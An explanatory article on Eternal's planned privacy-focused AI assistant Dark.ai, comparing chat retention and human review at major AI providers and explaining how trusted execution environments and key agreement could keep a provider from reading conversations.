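# Dark.ai: the encrypted AI assistant planned by Zomato's parent company, Eternal

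## What Eternal announced and what it has left out

Dark.ai is an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant that Eternal, a listed Indian company, is developing and hopes to launch worldwide by the end of 2026. Eternal owns Zomato, a food delivery service, and Blinkit, which delivers groceries and household goods within minutes. People will talk to Dark.ai much as they do to ChatGPT or Claude. Its selling point is privacy. Eternal says it will be unable to read users' conversations, even if compelled to.

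Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Zomato, announced Dark.ai on 21 October 2026. Eternal was testing it internally at the time and had published no technical description of it. Most of what outsiders know comes from that day, when Goyal posted a teaser on X, Eternal published a letter to shareholders, and management took questions from analysts.

The teaser, released before Eternal's quarterly results, showed a web address, the words "coming soon" and a photograph of two screens with the logo "Dark by Eternal", according to NDTV Profit's *Deepinder Goyal Teases 'Dark.ai' From Eternal Ahead Of Q2 Results* (2026). Reporters could not yet tell whether Dark.ai was a model, a piece of software or some other kind of venture, according to Business Today's *After Temple, Deepinder Goyal teases Dark.ai* (2026). Eternal answered that question in its shareholders' letter for the second quarter of the 2027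 financial year (July to September 2026), which it filed with the BSE, one of India's main stock exchanges. On the analyst call, the finance chief, Akshant Goyal, gave some details about the project's age and cost.

Deepinder Goyal announced in January 2026 that he would step down as Eternal's chief executive, and Albinder Dhindsa, the head of Blinkit, took over on 1 February. Goyal became vice chairman. Storyboard18 (2026) reported that his term would last five years and that he would stay involved in long-term strategy, governance, leadership development and ethics.

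Goyal seems to have left only his executive job at Eternal, though some later coverage gives a different impression. On 6 November he posted the question "Why did I leave Eternal?", which a reader could take to mean that he had left the company altogether. But NDTV Profit's *Why Did Deepinder Goyal Leave Eternal?* (2026), which reproduces the post, also mentions his plan to stay on the board. *Zomato Founder Deepinder Goyal Opens Ether, the AI Platform His 'Rogue' Engineers* (Faisal, 2026), published on 3 December, still calls him vice chairman. Most of his own effort now goes into Temple, a separate private company that makes a wearable health device.

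### The argument of the letter

Goyal begins by recalling that "a few months ago" Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said that Claude might be conscious. Goyal writes that he then "coaxed" Claude into telling him how it felt about him. It replied that it resented him for leaving chats unfinished and for other things he did not remember. ETV Bharat's *Zomato Parent Eternal Unveils New AI Chat Agent Initiative, Promises Greater Privacy* (2026) quotes this passage at greatest length.

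He concedes that the answer was probably confabulation. In the study of memory disorders, the word describes patients who fill gaps with invented stories that they sincerely believe. Applied to a language model, it means a fluent and apparently meaningful answer with no reliable basis. A model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of people who feel neglected, so if a user presses for a confession of feelings, one becomes a likely continuation. The complaint about unfinished chats would also fit almost anyone who uses an assistant, so its apparent accuracy proves little.

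Research has also found that models' reports about themselves are unreliable, though sometimes accurate. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey knew the right answer and could check the model's reports against it, but nobody could check Claude's reported resentment of Goyal that way.

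Goyal uses this to support his argument. Mathur's *Can AI keep your secrets safe?* quotes him as writing, "But that is exactly the point. I had no way to know. Nobody does." He then discusses where the record of his conversations is kept, who might read it, and what a future system might do with it.

The anecdote supports the argument for encryption less than it seems to. Encryption affects who can read a file of old chats, but not whether Claude resents anyone. An assistant built on any other language model could just as easily make up a grudge. The anecdote is best read as what prompted the argument, whose merits don't depend on it.

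The argument proper concerns stored conversations. Many assistants let users refuse to have their chats used for training future models. Goyal contends that this refusal leaves other routes open, and Mint lists five that he names:

- retention policies, the rules on how long a company keeps chats
- legal holds, which oblige a company to preserve records for a dispute or investigation
- abuse reviews, in which a company checks conversations for misuse
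- human audits, in which people read some of them
- third-party logging, in which an outside supplier's systems keep a record

How far each of these applies depends on the service, and Goyal complains that users cannot see which ones do. He writes that every chat with a mainstream assistant carries "a small asterisk in your head," the thought that "someone, someday, somewhere, can read this."

He then argues that the asterisk makes the assistants less useful. Founders and scientists hold back the ideas they most need help with. Journalists keep unpublished drafts away from AI, in some cases, he says, because of a ban. Ordinary users avoid questions about their health, money or relationships. He reasons that a model given only part of a problem gives a worse answer, so a service that removed the fear would give better answers even with the same model. Aditya Narayana K, co-founder of Mirror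 Security, made a similar point in Outlook Business' *Dark.ai*, saying that an assistant that can safely work on the real problem may have more commercial value than a stronger one that sees only a sanitised version.

The claim that people open up once they feel safe seems plausible, but the direct evidence for it in the letter is Goyal's own experience. He wanted an AI that he could talk to "without being judged, without any fear, and without leaving a trace". After some months with Dark, as he also calls the product, he says he reveals more and goes deeper into his research. He is an unusual test case because he knows the people who built the system and has a say over the company that runs it, whereas a customer in another country would have to take both on trust. His experience supports the claim, but it cannot show that users are in fact safe.

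### The promises, and what the terms mean

Goyal describes the system only briefly, writing that "Dark uses fine-tuned frontier open-weight models, running inside our own infrastructure." Each term limits what Eternal is claiming.

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer has adjusted through training. Most of the best-known assistants run on models whose developers keep the weights private. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it. "Frontier" is a loose word for the most capable current models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it answers. So Eternal has adjusted one or more existing models rather than building one from nothing.

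Running a trained model on a user's message to produce an answer is called inference. Because Eternal has the model's weights, it can run inference on machines it controls, and no outside model company needs to see the message. This does not prevent Eternal itself from reading conversations, since its machines handle all of them. Outlook Business rightly warns that open weights do not make a service private.

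The promise about Eternal itself depends on encryption, which scrambles readable text, known as plaintext, so that only someone with the right key, essentially a long secret number, can unscramble it. Under end-to-end encryption, used by messaging apps such as Signal, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them.

With an AI assistant, the second end is much less obvious. One end is the user's phone or laptop. The other is a model running on the provider's computers, where inference ordinarily requires plaintext. Mathur reports that the letter also uses the label "zero-access", which usually describes storage in which the provider keeps an encrypted file but not its key. A service could fully honour that for saved chats and still expose each message for the seconds in which the model processes it. A customer therefore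 can't tell from either label whether anyone at Eternal could read messages during inference.

Goyal nonetheless says categorically, "We cannot read your conversations, even if we are forced to." He is claiming that the company is unable to read them, whereas most privacy policies describe what a company will or won't do with data. A company that only promises not to look can change its mind, employ someone who breaks the rules or receive a court order. Shalini Sankarshana, managing director of Planview India, made the same distinction in Outlook Business between controlling how a provider uses data and designing a system in which the provider may be unable to reach the data at all. Such a system protects the customer better if the claim is true, but the claim is harder to establish because one overlooked copy of the plaintext or the key would make it false.

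Eternal also promises that Dark.ai will have an encrypted memory layer, controlled by users, that stores context from earlier conversations for use in later ones. Goyal claims "the absolute best quality of answers we have seen from any LLM" (a large language model, the type of AI behind these assistants) and says benchmarks, or standard test results, will follow soon. He says Eternal trained the models "to not please you" but to tell users what the models "think is the truth". He is aiming Dark.ai at "power users", by which he means founders, researchers, scientists, enterprises and governments.

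### When the project began

Several reports, including those by ETV Bharat and Mint, present the exchange with Claude as the origin of Dark.ai. The dates Eternal's managers have given do not easily fit this account.

| Date | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2025 | Development of Dark.ai begins | Akshant Goyal, on the analyst call ("about a year") |
| 21 January 2026 | Deepinder Goyal announces that he will step down as chief executive | Goyal's letter to shareholders |
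| "A few months" before 21 October 2026 | Amodei's remark, followed by Goyal's exchange with Claude | Goyal's October letter |
| "A few months" before 21 October 2026 | Internal use of Dark.ai begins | Goyal's October letter |
| 21 October 2026 | Public announcement | Goyal, on X and in the letter |
| By the end of 2026 | Hoped-for global launch | Goyal's October letter |

The dates do not support the simple story that a strange reply from Claude led Eternal to start building a rival. Goyal gives no exact date for Amodei's remark, but "a few months" would normally put it, and the conversation that followed, around the middle of 2026. By the finance chief's account, the project was already more than half a year old by then, and employees may have been using an early version. Both men were speaking loosely, and a generous reading of each phrase narrows the gap. Work on a general assistant could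 also have started first and turned towards privacy later. Mathur's more careful wording, that Goyal's uncertainty "helped shape" the focus on private conversations, fits either explanation.

### The business terms

Management calls Dark.ai a "zero one bet". According to Business Today, this means that either the product becomes a global business or Eternal shuts it down. Business Standard reports that Nugget, Eternal's AI product for enterprises, is the same type of bet. Business Standard's own term for Dark.ai is a "wild card".

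Dark.ai has no revenue and no settled business model, according to EconoTimes' *Eternal Says Dark.ai Is Part of Listed Company but Has No Revenue* (2026). Akshant Goyal told analysts that it could become profitable if it succeeds, that its costs are currently insignificant in Eternal's accounts, and that computing costs could rise with demand. Every answer requires inference, so a popular assistant is expensive to run from the start. Goyal expects the next 12 months to show whether any of Eternal's AI projects will matter to the company. Management has also suggested that the price may suit power users at first and that the product could later be "open for all".

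Eternal books the spending in a segment of its accounts called "Others", which also includes Nugget and Bistro, a quick food service. Financial Express reports that the segment lost Rs 91 crore in the quarter (a crore is ten million), slightly less than the Rs 94 crore it lost the quarter before. This is a rough check on the finance chief's statement, because Dark.ai's running costs must be fairly small unless something else in the segment is making a substantial profit. But the loss is calculated before depreciation, so it would not include the purchase of processors or servers. Those would appear under capital expenditure, which rose from Rs 711 crore to Rs 941 crore. Eternal has not disclosed how much of that, if any, was for Dark.ai.

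Eternal can afford to spend more. It had Rs 16,475 crore (roughly $1.7 billion) in cash at the end of September, even after a Rs 1,813 crore drop during the quarter, mainly from stocking up for the festive season.

Analysts at the brokerage Jefferies India, quoted in Mint's column on the results, named four things that will decide whether Dark.ai becomes a meaningful business: whether people adopt it, whether its privacy architecture is "independently verifiable", whether benchmarks show the quality of its models, and whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of answering their queries. "Independently verifiable" means that outsiders can check the architecture without relying on Eternal's word. On the day of the announcement, Eternal had offered no public evidence on any of the four.

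Eternal's shares closed 2.45% lower that day, at Rs 312.35 (Outlook Business, 2026). The drop is not good evidence of what investors thought of Dark.ai, because Eternal's profit also fell far short of forecasts. Net profit had nearly doubled from a year earlier, to Rs 125 crore, but forecasts ran from Rs 170 crore, the low end of Business Today's range, to Rs 304 crore in NDTV Profit (2026). Depreciation had risen as Blinkit opened stores. Tax took Rs 198 crore out of a pre-tax profit of Rs 323 crore, because the parent company was using up the last of the past losses that had shielded its profits from tax.

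The timing is another reason for caution. Before the results came out, NDTV Profit was already linking to a report that the shares had fallen more than 3%. Business Today says the drop came after the earnings call, but the call was scheduled for 5 pm, after regular trading had ended.

### The objection from January

Putting any of this money into Dark.ai seems inconsistent with what Goyal told shareholders nine months earlier. He wrote then that he was stepping down because he was drawn to ideas involving much riskier experimentation, of a kind "better pursued outside a public company like Eternal", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Eternal CEO Deepinder Goyal Resigns, Blinkit Chief Albinder Dhindsa to Take Over* (2026). He added that he would have pursued the ideas at Eternal if they belonged within its strategic scope, but "They do not." Business Today compared that position with the October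 call. Dark.ai looks much like high-risk experimentation, since its own managers expect it either to go global or to fail.

Goyal may not have contradicted himself. If development began around October 2025, Dark.ai was already under way inside Eternal when he wrote the January letter. He may have counted it as within the company's scope and meant other ideas, especially Temple. Still, few shareholders who read the letter would have guessed that a food delivery group was building an AI assistant for governments and scientists.

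According to reports of the call, management's reply dealt more with money than with scope. Management said Eternal has "the balance sheet to invest" in such businesses if necessary, provided they show long-term returns, and that the company is leaning towards technology over services. Business Standard itself argues that Eternal needs AI to manage all its digital businesses anyway. That is a better reason to employ AI engineers than to sell a confidential assistant to the public, which requires a reputation for security that delivering meals does not build.

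Goyal's two ventures are also less separate than the January letter implied. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in November that Temple's wearable is to include an AI companion, with privacy promises strikingly similar to Dark.ai's. Temple says conversations will be end-to-end encrypted, will never reach the model providers, and will be inaccessible to its own team. It is not known whether the two products share any engineers or code. Eternal's shareholders have some interest in the answer because they own a stake in only one of the companies.

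### What remains undisclosed

Eternal has left the following out of its public statements:

- It has not named the open-weight models that it started from, or described the fine-tuning beyond its aims.
- It has not explained the encryption. Sunny K S (2026), in *Deepinder Goyal Goes Dark*, asks who holds the keys, what protects a message during processing, what an administrator can reach, and how the system handles backups, deletion and memory. The letter lacks the technical detail to answer any of this.
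- It has published no independent security assessment and has not committed itself to one.
- It has released no benchmarks, although Goyal's claim about answer quality depends on them.
- It has set no price and no firm launch date.
- It has given no budget or plan for capital spending, and it has named nobody as the product's dedicated head.

Mint reported that Eternal had not said which business entity would house Dark.ai. EconoTimes reports that the listed parent is developing the product itself, though Eternal could still move it into a subsidiary.

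The missing encryption design is a more serious omission than the price or budget, because the design is what Eternal is selling. Companies often withhold a price until launch, and a small experimental project may not need a public budget. Rivals with privacy as their main pitch, including Confer, from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, and Proton's Lumo, are already competing for the same customers. For now, someone choosing between them and Dark.ai can judge Dark.ai's design only by one sentence from Goyal.

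By early December 2026 there was no sign of a launch, a public test version or the promised benchmarks. On 2 December Eternal did open a different AI product, Ether, to outside customers. Ether lets employees of large organisations build their own apps and automated workflows by describing them in plain words. Abrar (2026) reports in *Deepinder Goyal opens Ether, AI platform built by 'rogue' Zomato engineers* that Eternal is entering partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, to support it. Ether's selling points are nearly the opposite of Dark.ai's, because it gives employers control over access and an audit trail of what their staff do.

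Eternal released Ether after nine months of internal use. It reported that 3,363 people had built something on it in that period, and counted more than 5,000 apps, workflows and AI agents. The only published account of anyone using Dark.ai is Goyal's own.

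## What ordinary AI assistants keep and who can see it

Goyal's complaint about mainstream assistants is largely correct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let consumers opt out of having their chats used for training, but they still store those chats for anywhere from three days to as long as the user keeps them. Their terms differ considerably, though, and a business with the right contract can already get much of what Goyal wants if it trusts the provider to honour the contract.

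When a founder asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (Google's assistant) how to sell her company, her browser encrypts the message before sending it, and the provider's servers decrypt it on arrival. The provider then saves the question and answer in her account so that she can return to them from another device. Providers normally encrypt saved chats on disk but hold the keys themselves, so the encryption protects her from someone who steals a disk but not from the provider.

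Software also checks the exchange for signs of misuse. If it flags something, or if she sends feedback, the provider may keep the text for a different length of time. If she attached a spreadsheet in ChatGPT and it was saved to her library, it stays there after she deletes the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

### How long the text stays

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. It then schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the account or has a security or legal reason to keep it. Anthropic also removes conversations within 30 days of the user deleting them, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Google deletes conversations after 18 months by default, even if the user does nothing, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users can change this period to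 three months, 36 months or no limit.

Refusing training does more than Goyal's argument suggests, because it can considerably shorten how long a company keeps a chat, even though it doesn't make the chat private. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of her chats for up to five years. De-identified means without account details, although the text itself can still identify her. If she later withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using her chats for future training but doesn't remove them from finished models or training runs already under way. At Google, turning off a setting called "Keep activity" cuts retention to 72 hours.

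Temporary chats are the other option for consumers. In *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises not to train on these chats while they remain temporary, but says it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
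| Consumer chat picked out for safety or review | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years for the text, 7 years for safety scores | Up to 3 years once a human reviewer has handled it |
| Ordinary business use | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Administrator decides |
| Business use with storage turned off | Nothing after the request, with exceptions | Nothing after the reply, with exceptions | Up to 72 hours |

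The business rows for OpenAI and Anthropic describe their APIs, which let a customer's own software send requests to a model. The Google entries describe the Gemini app on a work account.

### Who may read it

Google is the most explicit about people reading chats. Its reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and to suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. This helps less when the contents can identify the user, as in a conversation about selling a named company. Google tells users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

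Turning off Keep activity stops chats from being reviewed to improve Google's services, but chats, including temporary ones, can still be reviewed to protect "Google, our users and the public". If a reviewer has already handled a chat, deleting it from the account does not delete the reviewer's copy.

Abuse review usually begins with software. Anthropic's automated systems score chats for possible breaches of its usage policy. If they flag a chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, so an innocent conversation flagged by mistake could be kept for much longer than its author expected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies in its consumer retention terms which employees may open a chat, or how many do. Goyal's point that users cannot see what happens to their conversations seems strongest here.

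Users may not realize that sending feedback can let people read their chats. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep activity and then reports a bad answer, Google receives up to 24 hours of their earlier chats as context. Trained staff review the material, and Google can keep it for three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

### Outside suppliers

The letter's complaint about third-party logging covers several arrangements. The most familiar is a connected app, such as a calendar or an outside database. When an assistant uses one, the company running that service receives part of the conversation and keeps it under its own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn customers about this. When an assistant looks up a web page, the site's publisher can also log the address it requested.

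AI services also rely on other suppliers that users are unlikely to notice. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt incoming traffic for business customers who choose American or European processing. The text can therefore be readable on Cloudflare's machines before it reaches the model, though this doesn't show that Cloudflare records it. Businesses can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud or through a version that Google manages, in which case the cloud company handles the data and sets the retention rules.

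If Eternal runs the models on its own infrastructure, as it plans to, fewer of these companies would handle users' data. Some still would if Dark.ai can search the web or connect to other apps.

### When a court intervenes

All three companies reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it. OpenAI had to do so in 2025 because of a copyright case, which affected ordinary ChatGPT users who were not parties to it. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied text. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

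The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with API customers who lacked a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. As OpenAI told users, the order did not change their control over whether their chats were used for training. But OpenAI still had to keep the chats they deleted, even if they had opted out of training.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved its termination on 9 October, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

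In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which went further than requiring it to preserve them. OpenAI argued that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. A protective order restricts who on the publishers' side may see the conversations, so they were not made public, but lawyers still gained access to the conversations of a great many people who had no part in the lawsuit.

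The case supports Goyal's claim that a court can override a company's deletion policy. It also shows that conversations can be protected without encryption. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored copies of their conversations.

### Whether legal privilege protects a chat

People who use an assistant to think through a legal problem face a related risk, because their chats may not be legally protected. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence, and the separate work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Two federal rulings on 10 February 2026 differed on whether such protection extends to AI chats.

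In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence. Agents found them on devices they seized, and his lawyers claimed privilege over about 31 documents. Judge Jed Rakoff, in Manhattan, rejected the claim and gave his reasons in a written opinion on 17 February. He found that Claude is not a lawyer and that the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' chats and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The work-product claim failed because the executive's lawyers had not directed him to prepare the documents.

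In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make a woman representing herself hand over material about her use of AI tools such as ChatGPT. Litigants lose work-product protection if they disclose material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Patti saw ChatGPT as a tool and concluded that typing material into it was not such a disclosure.

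The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the woman in Michigan was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and worked without their instructions. Both are trial court rulings, which other judges need not follow.

*Heppner* is a mixed precedent for Dark.ai. If Eternal could not read or disclose a chat, a user would have a better answer to Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but she would still not have been talking to a lawyer. Encryption that shuts out the provider also would not have protected Heppner's documents, because agents found them on his own devices.

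### What business customers can get, and why companies keep logs

The established companies offer a reasonable solution to much of this, at least for large customers. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the prompt or the answer after processing a request. OpenAI grants it to approved API customers. Anthropic also offers it by arrangement, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the Free, Pro and Max plans and the ordinary Team and Enterprise chat interfaces.

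Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged material for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after giving written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content. Some features need to store data to work, so the agreement may not cover a customer's use of them.

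Without such an agreement, API customers at both companies should expect their data to be stored for about 30 days. Anthropic's pages don't quite agree on this, so 30 days is the cautious assumption for its customers. *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while the company's developer documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except with its most capable models.

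A business account may give an employee more privacy from the AI company, but it can also let her employer read her conversations. Google lets administrators choose how long to keep Gemini conversations, including indefinitely, according to its Google Workspace guidance. Anthropic stores transcripts from some work sessions for six years by default for organisations that use its compliance tools.

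The main argument for keeping logs is safety. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Software that examines each exchange separately and then discards it may miss the pattern. Some of the misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials, so the logs can protect the customer as well as the public. The letter mentions abuse review only as a way conversations can be exposed.

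Anthropic acted on this argument on 9 June 2026, when its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform that offered them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that customers in regulated industries objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use. On 19 August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer zero retention. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1.

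Anthropic and OpenAI then settled on similar designs, in which the customer stores the logs in infrastructure it controls and the provider's automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. OpenAI's, called Private Safety Processing, shows OpenAI the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. While its system rolls out, Anthropic has offered eligible customers zero retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For others, the 30-day rule remains the default.

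These arrangements make the letter's case weaker for enterprises and governments, two of the groups Goyal hopes to attract. Big organisations can negotiate control over their logs and still use the strongest closed models. Individual founders, researchers and journalists generally can't, so the gap Goyal describes is real for them.

### Whether people actually hold back

Goyal's commercial argument depends on people withholding their most valuable questions, but the evidence suggests that many worry about privacy and share sensitive information anyway. Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, surveyed about 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries for its *2025 Data Privacy Benchmark Study*. It found that 64% worried about accidentally exposing sensitive information through generative AI, yet nearly half admitted entering personal employee data or other non-public information.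 One might have expected more restraint from people whose jobs involve protecting data.

Consumers also disclose a great deal. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That category ranges from exercise plans to frightening symptoms, so the figure does not measure how much people reveal, but it suggests that people are not generally reluctant to discuss health.

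Some users share freely with chatbots because they overestimate their legal protection. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed the law protected these conversations as it protects sessions with a licensed therapist. The sample is too small to estimate how common this mistake is, but the finding suggests a problem for Dark.ai's marketing, because people who already feel safe have little reason to pay for more privacy.

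Goyal could still be right, since someone who asks an assistant about a rash may keep an unpatented invention to herself. These studies don't test his prediction, which would require comparing what the same person tells an assistant whose provider can read her chats with what she tells one whose provider can't, and checking whether the extra detail improves the answers.

His statement that journalists "are being banned to share their unpublished work with AI", as ETV Bharat quotes it, is too broad, because newsroom rules vary. In 2023, the Associated Press urged staff not to put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools, which would rule out many drafts. The New York Times was more permissive, Max Tani reported in *Semafor* in February 2025. It forbade staff to enter confidential information from sources but let them use approved AI tools for tasks such as suggesting edits, so it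 did not ban sharing unpublished work altogether.

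## How a server can answer a message its operator cannot read

The servers of messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp only pass along ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) that the big successes of end-to-end encryption, such as private messages and backups, all involved data that no server needed to process.

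A language model does arithmetic on numbers that stand for the words of the prompt, and ordinary encryption hides everything about those words except roughly how many there are. If Eternal fed a founder's encrypted question into a normal model, the answer would be gibberish. A more capable model would not help, because a useful answer depends on the question. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) notes that the formal definition of secure encryption rules out getting anything meaningful from ciphertext alone.

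A computer other than the user's phone has to decrypt the message, unless the user runs the model herself or the service uses a method for computing on data it cannot read. Most comparable services decrypt it in their data centres, inside a sealed-off part of a processor.

### Whether "end-to-end" is a fair name

Knodel and colleagues at New York University and Cornell think companies should not describe this arrangement as end-to-end encryption. Encrypted messaging relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of attack, and on the app and the phone working properly. Sealed hardware also relies on the design of a chip, on everyone who made and installed it, and on an authority that vouches for it. They consider the two kinds of security incomparable, so they think a company that swaps one for the other should tell its users. Green calls Apple's version "a vastly weaker guarantee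 than encryption", although he also thinks it is much better than letting ordinary servers handle the text.

Two law professors, Christakis and Swire, are more accommodating in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). They examine Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta's AI assistant that Meta announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and its own AI app. The conversation is encrypted from the phone to the sealed hardware, so in their view Meta has moved the second "end" into its own data centre. They accept that this differs from encryption between two people and call it "operator-blind processing", which seems to me the better name.

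Under Knodel and colleagues' definitions, calling a standalone assistant "end-to-end encrypted" also guarantees little. They define a third party as anyone other than the sender and the intended recipient, and they do not count a company as a third party when someone puts a question directly to its cloud assistant. On that reading, an ordinary encrypted connection to ChatGPT already runs between two ends, the user and OpenAI, even though OpenAI can read everything. Goyal's statement that Eternal "cannot" read conversations is a much stronger promise, and Eternal needs a technical mechanism to fulfill it.

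Eternal has not disclosed how its server would answer messages the company cannot read. Running the models on its own machines does not prevent Eternal from reading the messages, because its administrators control the computers that process the text.

Encrypting the network connection and the disks does not protect what Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes as data "in use". While an ordinary program runs, its data sits in memory as plaintext, and anyone with enough control over the machine can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists several companies that already sell AI services built on TEEs, including NEAR AI, Venice and Tinfoil. Judging by how the field works, Dark.ai will most likely use one too, because the alternatives are either much slower or limited to smaller models.

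### What happens inside a TEE

Knodel and colleagues compare a TEE to a lockbox that runs a program. Someone loads the program, and the box takes an input and returns an output. The machine's owner should be unable to watch the program run or change what it does. The hardware can also produce a signed statement identifying the program in the box, a process called remote attestation.

The box alone does not hide what goes in and out. The user's device also has to encrypt the input so that only a key inside the box can decrypt it, and the program has to encrypt the output before releasing it.

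A language model normally runs on two kinds of chip. The main processor receives and prepares the message, then a graphics processor (GPU) does most of the arithmetic. Protecting only one chip would expose the text on the other. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to protect the GPU: use one with built-in support for confidential computing, or extend the protection of the main processor's TEE to cover it. Meta combines a protected AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs that have built-in support for confidential computing.

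A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The user's device asks the server for an attestation and includes a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs the fingerprint, the nonce and a public key belonging to the TEE.
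3. The device checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker and that the fingerprint matches a version it has been set to accept. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The device and the TEE agree on a secret session key.
5. The device encrypts the question with that key and sends the ciphertext.
6. The TEE decrypts the question and runs the model on it within the protected memory of the processor and GPU.
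7. The TEE encrypts the answer, returns it and erases its working data.

The designer chooses what the fingerprint covers. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A system prompt is standing instructions the provider gives the model before the user's message. Including it in the fingerprint would be useful for Dark.ai, because Eternal promises answers that don't flatter the user. If Eternal later edited the prompt to make the model more agreeable, the fingerprint would change.

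A matching fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it keeps conversations private. An approved version that copied every conversation to a log outside the TEE would still pass the check. Someone has to examine the code and confirm that the fingerprint belongs to it.

### How the two sides agree on a key

The phone and the TEE need to share a secret even though every message between them passes through Eternal's servers. The standard solution is Diffie-Hellman key agreement.

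Both sides start with two public numbers, a large prime *p* and a base *g*. The phone picks a secret number *a* and the TEE picks a secret number *b*. They then exchange

*A* = *g*^*a* mod *p* and *B* = *g*^*b* mod *p*,

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The phone raises *B* to the power *a*, the TEE raises *A* to the power *b*, and both arrive at the same number:

*K* = *B*^*a* mod *p* = *A*^*b* mod *p* = *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*.

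Suppose *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, and the phone picks 6 while the TEE picks 15. The phone sends 8 and the TEE sends 19. Both then calculate *K* = 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and with numbers this small could find the secrets by trial and error. Real systems use enormous numbers, or a related method based on elliptic curves, to make that search hopeless. They also run *K* through another function to produce the encryption key.

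If *x* is the question, *M* the model and *y* = *M*(*x*) the answer, then Eternal's ordinary servers carry only

*c* = Enc(*K*, *x*) on the way in and *r* = Enc(*K*, *y*) on the way out.

The attestation must cover *B* as well as the software. Otherwise, Eternal could forward a genuine attestation from a genuine TEE but replace *B* with a number of its own. The phone would then agree on a key with Eternal without detecting the switch. Eternal could read the question, encrypt it again and pass it to the TEE, and the founder would still receive a normal answer.

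The hardware therefore has to sign *B* together with the fingerprint *m* and the nonce *n*:

*s* = Sign(hardware key; *m*, *B*, *n*).

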